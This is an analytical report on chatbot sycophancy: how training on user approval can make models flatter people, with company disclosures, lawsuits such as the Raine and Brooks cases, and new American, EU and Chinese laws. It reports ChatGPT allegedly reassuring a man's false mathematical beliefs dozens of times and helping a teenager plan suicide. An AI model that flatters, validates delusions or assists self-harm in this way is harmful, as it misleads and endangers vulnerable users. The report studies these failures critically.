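Anthropic says it decides which answers are appropriate in reinforcement learning by combining human preference data with data based on its own thinking about Claude's ideal character. It defines the human data as feedback from "real people about how Claude should act", which could mean paid workers, Claude's users or both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 confirms that paid workers choose between answers. It also says that post-training aims at the values in Claude's constitution, the company's published description of how Claude should behave.

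Relying on paid workers would not remove the pressure towards flattery, because Sharma and colleagues found that Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred agreement. Anthropic's data on Claude's character could counteract that preference, depending on how much weight Anthropic gives the data.

Anthropic has also looked for flattery by Claude in chats where people asked it for guidance, which doesn't require treating their approval as a reward. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these chats and in 25% of those about relationships. It then used the situations that most often led to sycophancy to create artificial training examples for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and it improved in other subjects too.

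These are the company's own measurements, but the method is promising because it starts from the conversations where flattery is most common. It can also go too far, since a chatbot that discourages people with good ideas is no more accurate than one that praises bad ideas. Anthropic reported that sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 had "markedly improved" over the previous Sonnet model, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses.

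Google, Meta and xAI have disclosed different parts of the process, so their statements are difficult to compare directly.

| Company | What it has disclosed | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It added a thumbs reward in 2025, trained GPT-5's router on preferences and tracks return visits | Which user signals train its 2026 models, and with what weights |
| Anthropic | It combines human preferences with its own data on Claude's character | Whether the human preferences include users' clicks |
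| Google | It promised that Gemini 3 would tell users what they need to hear | Which signals it uses to achieve this |
| Meta | Its researchers trained on predicted hearts in a trial and tested chat characters on engagement | Whether its current products use the same methods |
| xAI | It published both users' preference for Grok 4.1 and the model's higher sycophancy rate | How much users' choices influenced the training |

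The Google and xAI statements date from November 2025 and Meta's experiments are older, so any of the three companies may have changed its methods since. Meta's researchers disclosed the most by publishing the weights they gave to heart reactions, but those weights came from an experiment and don't show how much weight Meta AI gives to its users' approval today.

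## Lawsuits and investigations over engagement design

Outsiders can't tell from a finished model how its developer weighted the rewards used in training, but a court can order the developer to hand over its records. Lawsuits may therefore be the public's best chance of learning whether a chatbot company ever chose those weightings with revenue in mind. By early December 2026, ten American states, British Columbia and dozens of private plaintiffs had sued OpenAI, mostly over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. Many of them allege that the company made the chatbot agreeable to keep people using it. No court appears to have ruled on that allegation after a trial.

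### Defective product or deceptive practice

The plaintiffs mainly argue that a chatbot built to please is a defective product, and that selling it as safe is an unfair or deceptive business practice. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June against OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, includes both claims among its ten counts. The table summarises what the state must prove for the four kinds of claim that bear most on engagement.

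| Claim | Design or conduct | Knowledge | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective design | ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or its dangers outweigh its benefits | None needed | The defect caused foreseeable injuries |
| Negligence | OpenAI took too little care in designing or testing ChatGPT, or in warning users | The harm was foreseeable | The lack of care was a substantial factor in the harm |
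| Unfair practice | The practice does substantial injury that its benefits don't outweigh and consumers can't reasonably avoid | For penalties, OpenAI knew or should have known that it was unfair | The practice caused the injury |
| Deceptive practice | A claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | For penalties, OpenAI knew or should have known that it was deceptive | Being misled is likely to leave the consumer worse off |

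A product liability claim over a chatbot requires a court to accept that the chatbot is a product, and American product liability law developed mainly around physical goods. A mother whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide sued Character Technologies, which runs a companion app, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her suit to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the distinction.

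That distinction could help a plaintiff who attacks the training. A reward for user approval is a design choice that affects every conversation, and it is harder for a company to defend as speech than a particular sentence. Plaintiffs also often need to show that a safer design was feasible. Florida suggests that OpenAI could have left out the harmful features and listened to its own scientists about testing, but it doesn't propose a different reward. An obvious alternative would be to give user approval less weight. OpenAI later reduced sycophancy with GPT-5, which suggests that it could have done better sooner, though courts often restrict the use of later improvements as evidence that the earlier product was defective.

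A deception claim is easier to prove in one respect, because the state doesn't have to show that ChatGPT caused anyone's death. Florida cites OpenAI's assurances, including one that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". For this claim, how OpenAI trained the model matters mainly as evidence that the assurances were false.

A company's promises about training could also be deceptive. If OpenAI's records showed that it rewarded its models for keeping people in the app, its January 2026 promise not to optimise for time spent could become a legal problem. The promise doesn't cover return visits, and Florida doesn't cite it.

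### The Raine and Brooks suits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 after their son Adam, who was 16, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT's design fostered psychological dependence. According to passages that Florida quotes from their complaint, ChatGPT helped Adam plan his death. When he considered leaving a sign so that someone would try to stop him, it urged him not to leave one and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." The family's lawyers attribute answers like this to deliberate design choices.

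Allan Brooks, 48, runs a recruiting business in Ontario. According to the *Amended Complaint* that Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed in Los Angeles, he had no history of mental illness when he asked ChatGPT to explain pi in May 2025. Within weeks he believed he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. He asked the chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. He spent over 300 hours using ChatGPT in 21 days and contacted the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police.

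Brooks's lawyers allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic", knowing that some users would suffer depression and psychosis. They point to the chatbot's memory feature, its follow-up questions and its imitation of the way Brooks spoke. They also link the flattery directly to revenue. ChatGPT told Brooks that a paid subscription would let them collaborate "almost like lab partners", and he bought one.

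Brooks's upgrade shows that flattery can help sell a subscription, but not that OpenAI trained the model to do this. He may even have been unprofitable, since 300 hours of use in three weeks could easily cost more to serve than he paid for a flat subscription.

Neither Adam Raine nor Brooks was using HH, the version OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy, during the events in their cases. Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before its release, and Brooks's conversations about mathematics began after OpenAI had returned to GG. The thumbs reward that OpenAI says it introduced with HH therefore can't explain either case unless the company was already using those clicks. The plaintiffs need evidence about earlier training, such as the use of the side-by-side choices that the Wall Street Journal's sources described. Brooks's lawyers partly acknowledge this by arguing that the rollback didn't prevent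 what happened to him.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen suits in California's state courts before October, and that the courts had consolidated many of them as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. Tech Justice Law filed four more on 14 October and expected them to join the proceeding. A proposed class action filed in federal court on 13 October concerns the collection of children's data, not flattery.

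### Whether ChatGPT caused the harm

In its November 2025 answer to the family's lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing Adam Raine's death and blamed his misuse of the product, which violated its terms. It also argued that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides can be right about what is in the chat logs, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one answer and assist with a plan in another. The logs are unusually good evidence of what ChatGPT told him, but they can't establish what he would have done without it.

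In a claim about sycophancy, the plaintiff also has to show that the flattering design caused the harm. This means showing that the harm would not have happened with a more candid chatbot, not just that it would not have happened without a chatbot.

Suppose, as an invented example, that three in every 10,000 vulnerable users have a crisis while using a flattering chatbot, and that two would have had one with a candid chatbot. Flattery then accounts for one crisis in three. A family could not use these figures alone to show that flattery more likely than not caused their loss, which is the usual standard in American civil cases. They would need specific evidence from the conversations. A state can instead point to 100 extra crises per million such users and ask a court to stop the practice.

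Nobody has published figures like these for a real chatbot. Florida cites the month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users described earlier, but that study found only a correlation between heavy use and loneliness. The state also cites Drexel University research that found all six components of behavioural addiction in teenagers' online posts about chatbots. Such posts can show that some teenagers have a serious problem, but not how many do or whether a more candid chatbot would have prevented it.

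Brooks has one piece of evidence that a different chatbot could have given him the right answer. When he described his discoveries to Google's Gemini, it put the chance that they were real at "approaching 0%", which helped him stop believing in them. But Gemini saw a summary from a worried man, whereas ChatGPT was continuing a conversation that had lasted weeks. A fair test would give a more candid model the same conversation history.

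### The attorneys general's letter

In a letter dated 9 December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 states and other American jurisdictions warned thirteen companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (Attorneys General, 2025). The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Chai, whose engagement experiment was described earlier. The letter deals with training much more directly than Florida's later complaint.

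The attorneys general define sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, which may involve exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators". They argue that giving human feedback too much influence can make a model more sycophantic, and use rewards based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as their example. They cite research by Sharma and colleagues and OpenAI's own post-mortem. The diagnosis is reasonable but incomplete, since open models were already sycophantic before preference training.

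The sixth of the letter's sixteen requests to companies reads, "Separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety." Georgetown Law (2025) had proposed this in the same words a month earlier. The letter's seventh request is to make named executives responsible for sycophancy and to tie safety results to staff performance measures, "instead of just user growth or revenue".

The attorneys general don't say which decisions count as decisions about model safety. If those decisions include how much weight to give thumbs-up clicks, a company could no longer raise that weight to gain subscriptions. If they include only the final safety review, the product team could still choose the reward with retention in mind. Even under the broader reading, a company could argue that it uses ratings to measure helpfulness. The request about staff performance might have more effect, because an engineer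 whose bonus depends partly on a sycophancy score has a reason to object when a new reward makes that score worse.

The attorneys general also want mandatory training about sycophancy for everyone who provides human feedback. That would work for paid annotators, but no company could train a billion users before letting them rate responses. In the letter, the attorneys general don't ask companies to stop using those ratings.

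The companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to the changes, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The letter had no legal force, as Gizmodo pointed out, but it put the companies on notice, which could help a state later prove they knew of the danger. Six of the ten states that have since sued OpenAI had signed it, including Florida and West Virginia.

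### Florida's allegations about engagement

Florida's central claim about flattery is that OpenAI makes money when ChatGPT affirms "whatever users tell it" and draws them deeper into delusions. The state says longer conversations give OpenAI more training data, raise its market value and lead users to buy more expensive subscriptions. The Attorney General describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI rolled out in 2025 to manipulate people into deeper conversations.

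The public evidence doesn't support that description very well. Sycophancy appeared in chatbots years before 2025, including in models whose developers had tried to prevent it, and OpenAI says it was unintended in GPT-4o. Florida could still win the product claim without proving intent, because strict liability concerns the product, not the company's motives. The "unfair" and "deceptive" claims don't require an intention to flatter either.

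Florida cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations as evidence of flattery. In those conversations, ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This figure counts justified and unjustified agreement together. If most people ask whether ordinary, sensible things are true or possible, a good chatbot should mostly agree.

Florida says little about how OpenAI trained the model. It notes that ChatGPT's training involved human trainers and that OpenAI uses people's conversations to improve it. But it doesn't mention thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices or reward signals, and the only daily active user count it gives is for Loopt, Altman's first start-up. It also omits OpenAI's October 2025 goal of increasing daily users by 5%, which the New York Times had reported months earlier and which would have supported its argument about motive. Florida relies instead on accounts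 of rushed safety testing before GPT-4o's launch, which are more relevant to carelessness than to flattery.

OpenAI did not immediately comment when Florida sued, Quartz (2026) reported, but it had said publicly that it had safeguards for sensitive conversations, especially with teenagers. A separate criminal investigation concerns the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Prosecutors had reviewed the gunman's chat logs, and the Florida Attorney General said in June that the investigation was ongoing.

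### The subpoena and the federal inquiry

On 12 June 2026, eleven days after Florida sued, a group of states subpoenaed OpenAI for information on subjects including retention and sycophancy. The Associated Press reported on the investigation. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence and doesn't accuse a company of breaking the law.

Investigating both subjects together matters because OpenAI has publicly discussed retention and sycophancy but has not disclosed how one affects the other. Four employees told the Times that users returned more often to HH, the more flattering version, and OpenAI's unpublished results could show whether they did. Internal messages might show who knew this when the company approved the release. But companies usually give investigators such material in confidence, so the public may see it only if a state quotes it in a complaint or uses it at a trial.

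The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, had begun a broader inquiry in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character Technologies and xAI, to explain how they run chatbots that act as companions, including how they make money from engagement and test for harm, particularly to children. The agency can study an industry this way without first alleging a violation. The answers could lead to enforcement later, but the inquiry itself can't force a company to change its product.

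Investigators who ask how a company makes money from engagement might not learn how engagement affects its training. The company could accurately describe its subscriptions and advertisements without mentioning that its engineers use return visits to choose between models. Investigators would learn more by asking for the A/B test results behind each release and the reasons the company chose that model.

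### The suits of autumn 2026

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. They coordinated the suits, using the same lawyers and many identical passages.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they weren't. The Arizona Attorney General's announcement is titled *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. The suits also cover children's data, bad medical and tax advice, and AI agents that hacked other companies. Sycophancy is thus only one part of the case, and a state could win or settle without anyone establishing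 how OpenAI trained ChatGPT.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, and all the incidents in the complaints may predate that version, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states answered that it was far from clear that the current version was less dangerous. Common Sense Media had found the week before that some of the new protections didn't work as intended. The dispute is about protections for teenagers, which would not have helped Brooks even if they had worked perfectly.

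Matthew Bergman, who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center and is one of Brooks's lawyers, called the suits the most significant coordinated action states had ever taken against an AI company. With Florida's, OpenAI faced nine state cases. That put it in a difficult position because each was in a different court, and a ruling for OpenAI in one wouldn't necessarily end the others. As of mid-October, the eight new cases had just begun.

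California followed with a lawsuit in November. Its attorney general accused OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is, roughly, conduct that harms the health or safety of a whole community, and a court can order the company responsible to stop it and pay for the damage. Florida also makes a public nuisance claim.

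### Why the Meta settlement matters

In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. It showed that states can use ordinary consumer-protection law to obtain a very large sum over a product's design, although it doesn't bind other courts as a ruling might.

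A similar sum would be a serious problem for OpenAI, which in early December was trying to raise at most $20 billion from investors. State penalties could also be large. Florida law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and the state alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users there. If a court counted one violation for each of 1.8 million users, the maximum penalty in Florida alone would be $18 billion. Courts have a lot of discretion over how they count violations and how much they award, so this figure is not a forecast.

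So far, OpenAI faces a smaller coalition than Meta. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) compares the eight October plaintiffs with the 42 attorneys general who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. All of the eight states' attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans. More states may join, and the bipartisan letter of 2025 shows that members of both parties are concerned about chatbot flattery.

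ChatGPT also differs from social media in ways that could help either side. Meta mostly distributes other people's posts, and a federal law known as Section 230 gives websites broad protection from liability for what their users post. ChatGPT writes its own answers, so OpenAI probably can't rely on that protection to the same extent. But Meta earns more from advertising when people stay longer, while for most of ChatGPT's history longer conversations mainly raised OpenAI's costs. The states therefore need a more complicated account of OpenAI's motive, based on paid upgrades, return visits and the company's value to investors.

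The harmful design is also harder to isolate in a chatbot than in a social media app. Meta can turn off nighttime notifications or video autoplay, and an outsider can check that it has. A chatbot has no equivalent switch for flattery, which comes from several stages of training and affects answers on every subject. A court can order a company to make its model less sycophantic, but someone then has to define and measure sycophancy.

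Meta's settlement mainly changed what the company does for children. A similar agreement with OpenAI would probably strengthen age checks and parental controls without changing the reward signal for adults. After settling, Meta urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, and OpenAI is likewise asking the states for policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". That position is convenient for OpenAI, but it is also a fair response to the competitive problem, since a company that has to cut flattery when its rivals don't could lose users to them.

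### Remedies that would reach training

The October suits seek penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. This restriction would affect training in general but has little to do with user ratings.

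| Remedy | Who has asked for it | Effect on training with user approval |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about harmful answers | The 42 attorneys general, Florida | None |
| Age checks and parental controls | The Raine family | None for adults |
| Testing for sycophancy before release | The 42 attorneys general | Could block a bad model, but leaves the reward alone |
| Publishing changes to training after an incident | The 42 attorneys general | Would make some changes visible |
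| Separating revenue from safety decisions | The 42 attorneys general | Depends on whether reward weights count as safety decisions |
| No use of data from children under 13 without parental consent | Florida | Could remove their conversations and clicks from the data |
| Changes to how ChatGPT works | The eight states | Depends on the wording of the order |

Florida's request about children's data has the clearest precedent for an order that affects a trained model. In 2022, the Federal Trade Commission required the company formerly known as Weight Watchers to delete data it had illegally collected from children and destroy any algorithms built with it. A similar order over ChatGPT could force OpenAI to retrain a reward model without children's clicks. That would be a drastic step, and it would not address flattery learned from adults.

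A court could instead limit the weight that OpenAI gives to user approval, but the company could easily evade such a limit. A reward signal's influence depends on its scale as well as its weight. If OpenAI halves the weight on predicted thumbs-up and doubles the scores, the total reward and the resulting model stay the same. The company could also drop the signal from training and keep using ratings to choose which version to release.

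An order based on results would be harder to evade. A court could require OpenAI to have independent testers measure unjustified agreement before each release, including in long, personal conversations, and forbid it to release a model that did worse than the one it replaced. The company could still train on clicks, but it would have to correct the resulting flattery. If the order also gave an auditor access to the reward signals and A/B test results, the auditor could check whether OpenAI had put user approval or retention ahead of the independent test, as it put the results of a user trial ahead of its testers' doubts in April 2025.

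## Laws that limit design for engagement

A statute can bind every company in advance, whereas a court order binds one company after harm has happened. To reduce flattery, legislators could regulate the training signal (for example, by limiting the weight on thumbs-up clicks), regulate the resulting behaviour, or only require features such as warnings and break reminders. The first American chatbot laws mostly require features. Some newer ones restrict flattery and emotional dependence, but almost entirely for children, and none limits what developers may reward.

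### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers "companion chatbots". It defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Its duties apply to the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to people in the state.

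An operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. It must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break and must take reasonable measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

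Earlier drafts of California's SB 243 were stricter than the final law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the April 2025 draft required reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". These rewards are things the user receives, such as an unexpected "I miss you" message, not scores used in training. The limit protected adults as well as children and was still in the bill in July. The final law omits both this limit and the independent audits that the July draft required.

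*SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, traced sycophancy to reinforcement learning that favours pleasant short-term interactions. It also quoted the experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which a chatbot trained on simulated ratings encouraged a man to take methamphetamine.

The dropped limit might not have reduced flattery much anyway. A chatbot can praise someone without encouraging them to keep talking. The versions Meta trained on heart reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, so a regulator looking for attempts to prolong the conversation could have considered them an improvement.

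### New York's companion law

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, two months before California's. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours. Operators also need a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes that these duties apply to all users. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

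These reminders that the chatbot is a machine don't address flattery. Allan Brooks would have seen about 100 of them during his 300 hours with ChatGPT if he had received one every three hours. He already knew he was talking to a machine, but he needed to be told that his mathematics was wrong.

A small difference in wording affects whether state laws cover general assistants. California excludes bots used only for purposes such as productivity or technical assistance. New York excludes systems used primarily for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. An assistant that people use mostly for work but sometimes for personal advice could therefore be exempt in New York and covered in California.

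### Washington and Oregon

In March 2026, Washington and Oregon passed the first of these laws to restrict engagement techniques. Both take effect on 1 January 2027 and restrict those techniques only for minors. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares them with California's law.

Washington's HB 2225 requires chatbot operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. These include prompting the child to return for emotional support, discouraging breaks, and giving excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use. The rule applies when the operator knows the user is a minor, or when the chatbot is directed to minors.

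The Washington State Legislature's *HB 2225*, as introduced, prohibited these techniques outright. A later version, *ESHB 2225*, added the words "reasonable measures". The change matters because a chatbot's answers vary by chance. A model that praised excessively in one answer out of 10,000 would still do so 100 times in a million answers, and no developer could promise to prevent this in every conversation.

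The phrase "designed to" could make Washington's law the most likely to bring training records into court. A company might argue that its model learned to flatter users by accident, from their clicks. The plaintiff would then want to know whether engineers had noticed the flattery, kept the reward that caused it, or chosen that version of the model because it brought users back.

Oregon's SB 1546 requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from giving minors "a system of variable rewards or affirmations" to reinforce behaviour or maximise engagement. This requirement applies if the operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is a minor, so a company can't safely ignore signs such as talk of homework. The law covers only companion chatbots, which it defines as systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about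 emotional topics, and sustaining a personal dialogue. An assistant that only answers what people ask is probably not covered.

Oregon and Washington both let people harmed by a violation sue. In Oregon they can claim at least $1,000 per violation, while in Washington they sue under the state's general consumer-protection act. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) identifies such private lawsuits as a trend and a change from earlier AI laws, which mostly left enforcement to attorneys general.

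### California's Adam's Law

A later California law, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine, and the governor signed it on 10 September 2026. The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). From 1 July 2027, operators that admit users under 18 must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from giving these users "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, or claiming a special relationship with them.

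A June 2026 draft defined sycophancy differently. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the draft called a chatbot sycophantic if it validated users' preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of optimising engagement. The draft prohibited sycophancy likely to impair the user's autonomy, decisions or choices. To apply that definition, a regulator would have needed evidence about engagement, such as A/B test results, whereas applying the final wording requires only the conversation.

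The final wording makes violations easier to prove, but it covers less. The chatbot that excused a user's two-year lie to his girlfriend as "unconventional" hardly praised him, so its answer might comply even though it was the kind of validation that Cheng and colleagues measured.

Other parts of the law could reduce flattery without mentioning it. For children, operators must by default turn off memory of past conversations and push notifications, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Turning off memory may matter most, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving models a profile of the user increased inappropriate agreement. The time limits cost a company little if it charges a flat subscription.

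Of SB 1119's provisions, the restrictions on children's data come closest to regulating the training signal. An operator may use personal information gathered through the chatbot only as needed to provide or maintain a service the child requested, protect safety or security, or meet legal obligations. Improving a model isn't on that list, so the rule might stop a company from training a reward model on a child's clicks. The company could argue that retraining is part of maintaining the service, or remove everything that links the clicks to the child. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked for an explicit ban on training with children's conversations, but the final law doesn't contain one.

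The law may also affect adults. An operator that doesn't determine users' ages by a method set out in state law must give all its users in California the protections meant for children, including the limit on flattery.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must assess the risks to children and document what it did about them. Independent audits begin by 2029, although companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Auditors can see all the documents they reasonably need, which might include reward weights if an operator cites the chatbot's training as evidence that it has limited flattery.

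Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. For 100,000 children, the maximum would be $500 million for negligent violations and $1.5 billion for intentional ones. A company that saw its sycophancy score get worse and released the model anyway, as xAI did with Grok 4.1, might have trouble arguing that the violation was only negligent. Children and parents can sue too, but only over actual harm.

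SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the break reminders. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but the replacement duties start on 1 July. As written, the law will leave children in California with neither set of protections for six months, which looks like a drafting mistake.

Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law. The company had earlier joined Common Sense Media in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots, then put the effort on hold. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the June draft unless legislators made it less prescriptive. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025 because he feared it would amount to a ban on chatbots for minors.

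### Federal bills and attempts to override state law

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. Every 30 minutes, chatbots would have to remind all users that they are not talking to a human. As introduced, the bill did not limit flattery of adults or regulate how companies train chatbots.

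Federal efforts to override state AI laws have met resistance. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking advisers to draft legislation that would override them. The order exempted child-safety laws from the proposed legislation. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but this exemption gives states another reason to write rules that protect only children.

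### The European Union

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, protects adults as well as children. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others. A second ban, with a similar threshold of harm, covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

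The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the EU AI Act recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques when training on human feedback rewards them, even if nobody intended it. Training chatbots on thumbs-up clicks raises a very similar problem. The guidelines suggest that a company may be responsible even if its model learned to manipulate by accident, although the word "purposefully" in the Act's ban on manipulation seems to excuse it. However, the guidelines don't bind the courts, and a regulator would still have to prove the harm.

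Most of the experimental evidence would probably not meet that threshold. Cheng and colleagues found that people became less willing to make amends, which shows an influence on decisions but not significant harm. Ibrahim and colleagues measured only a small drop in social satisfaction. A case like Brooks's would be much stronger, though the regulator would have to show that manipulation, and not just error, had misled him.

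The planned Digital Fairness Act could lower this threshold. The Commission has said the act would address dark patterns (designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make), addictive features and unfair personalisation. Its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so new duties are probably years away. If the final law covers only visible features such as autoplay, it will not cover flattery that a model learned in training.

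### China

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on human-like interactive AI, meaning services that simulate human personality and interact emotionally with the public. The draft would bar providers from designing these services to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Providers would also have to assess users' dependence, intervene in serious cases, and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

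The draft would also require a provider to get a user's separate consent before training a model on their interaction data, unless another law provided otherwise. That data would probably include thumbs-up clicks and the conversations around them. The consent requirement would limit whose data a provider could use but not what it rewards in training. If most users agreed, the provider could train on their approval as heavily as before, subject to the ban on aiming for dependence.

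### A general assistant for adults

Suppose a company offers a general assistant only to adults and checks users' ages. People use it mainly for work but sometimes for personal advice. The company trains it with a reward that gives heavy weight to predicted thumbs-up clicks, so it flatters users.

| Law | Would it apply? | Would it limit the flattery? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Probably, since the assistant isn't used only for work | No |
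| New York | Perhaps not, if its primary use is for work | No |
| Washington HB 2225 | Probably, for notices that it isn't human | No, unless the operator knows a user is a minor |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Probably not, unless it is designed to simulate a relationship | No |
| California SB 1119 | Yes, but mainly for checking ages and explaining how | No, because it excludes children |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Yes | Only if the flattery is manipulative and causes or is likely to cause significant harm |
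| China's draft rules | If it interacts emotionally with users | Perhaps, if inducing dependence was a design goal |

The company could double the weight on thumbs-up ratings in training and still comply with all five state laws. That might change if it dropped the age checks, because California would then require it to limit flattery for all users from July 2027.

It is also unclear whether SB 243 covers general-purpose products, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* expects that doubt to continue. Industry groups wanted these products left out, but the Assembly committee's staff replied that people form intense attachments to general assistants too.

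To prove a violation in Europe, a regulator would need evidence beyond transcripts of the chatbot flattering users. It would need the company's weights, and preferably a version of the model trained without the clicks, to trace the flattery to the reward. Release records would also be relevant, because the company might have used the clicks only to choose between versions. The regulator would also have to connect the flattery to harmful decisions by real people.

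The state laws mainly bind operators, and the company that operates a chatbot may not have trained it. A small firm can build an app on another developer's model without any access to the reward used in training. The firm could add instructions or filters, or switch to another supplier, but it couldn't change how much weight the reward gives to thumbs-up ratings.

### Objections to regulating engagement

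The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the original limit in SB 243 violated the First Amendment. A blanket restriction on encouraging engagement would face strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. The group doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify restricting what adults could experience. A limit on "excessive praise" has a similar problem, because an official has to read what the chatbot wrote to decide whether the law was broken.

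The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in its analysis of SB 1119 that free speech belongs to people, and that a model that generates text on its own may not be expressing anyone's message. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a 2024 Supreme Court case that constitutional protection may weaken as an algorithm's choices become less connected to a human's. But the committee also cites legal scholars who think protection could apply if people carefully craft a model's output to reflect their own views.

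On that reasoning, a personality a company wrote for its chatbot might be better protected than flattery the chatbot learned from millions of clicks. A limit on reward weights might also be easier to defend than a limit on praise, because nobody would have to judge individual answers. Courts could still treat the choice of what to reward as an editorial decision. California has reason to be cautious. By April 2025, courts had blocked two of its earlier laws on children's online services, including one on addictive feeds.

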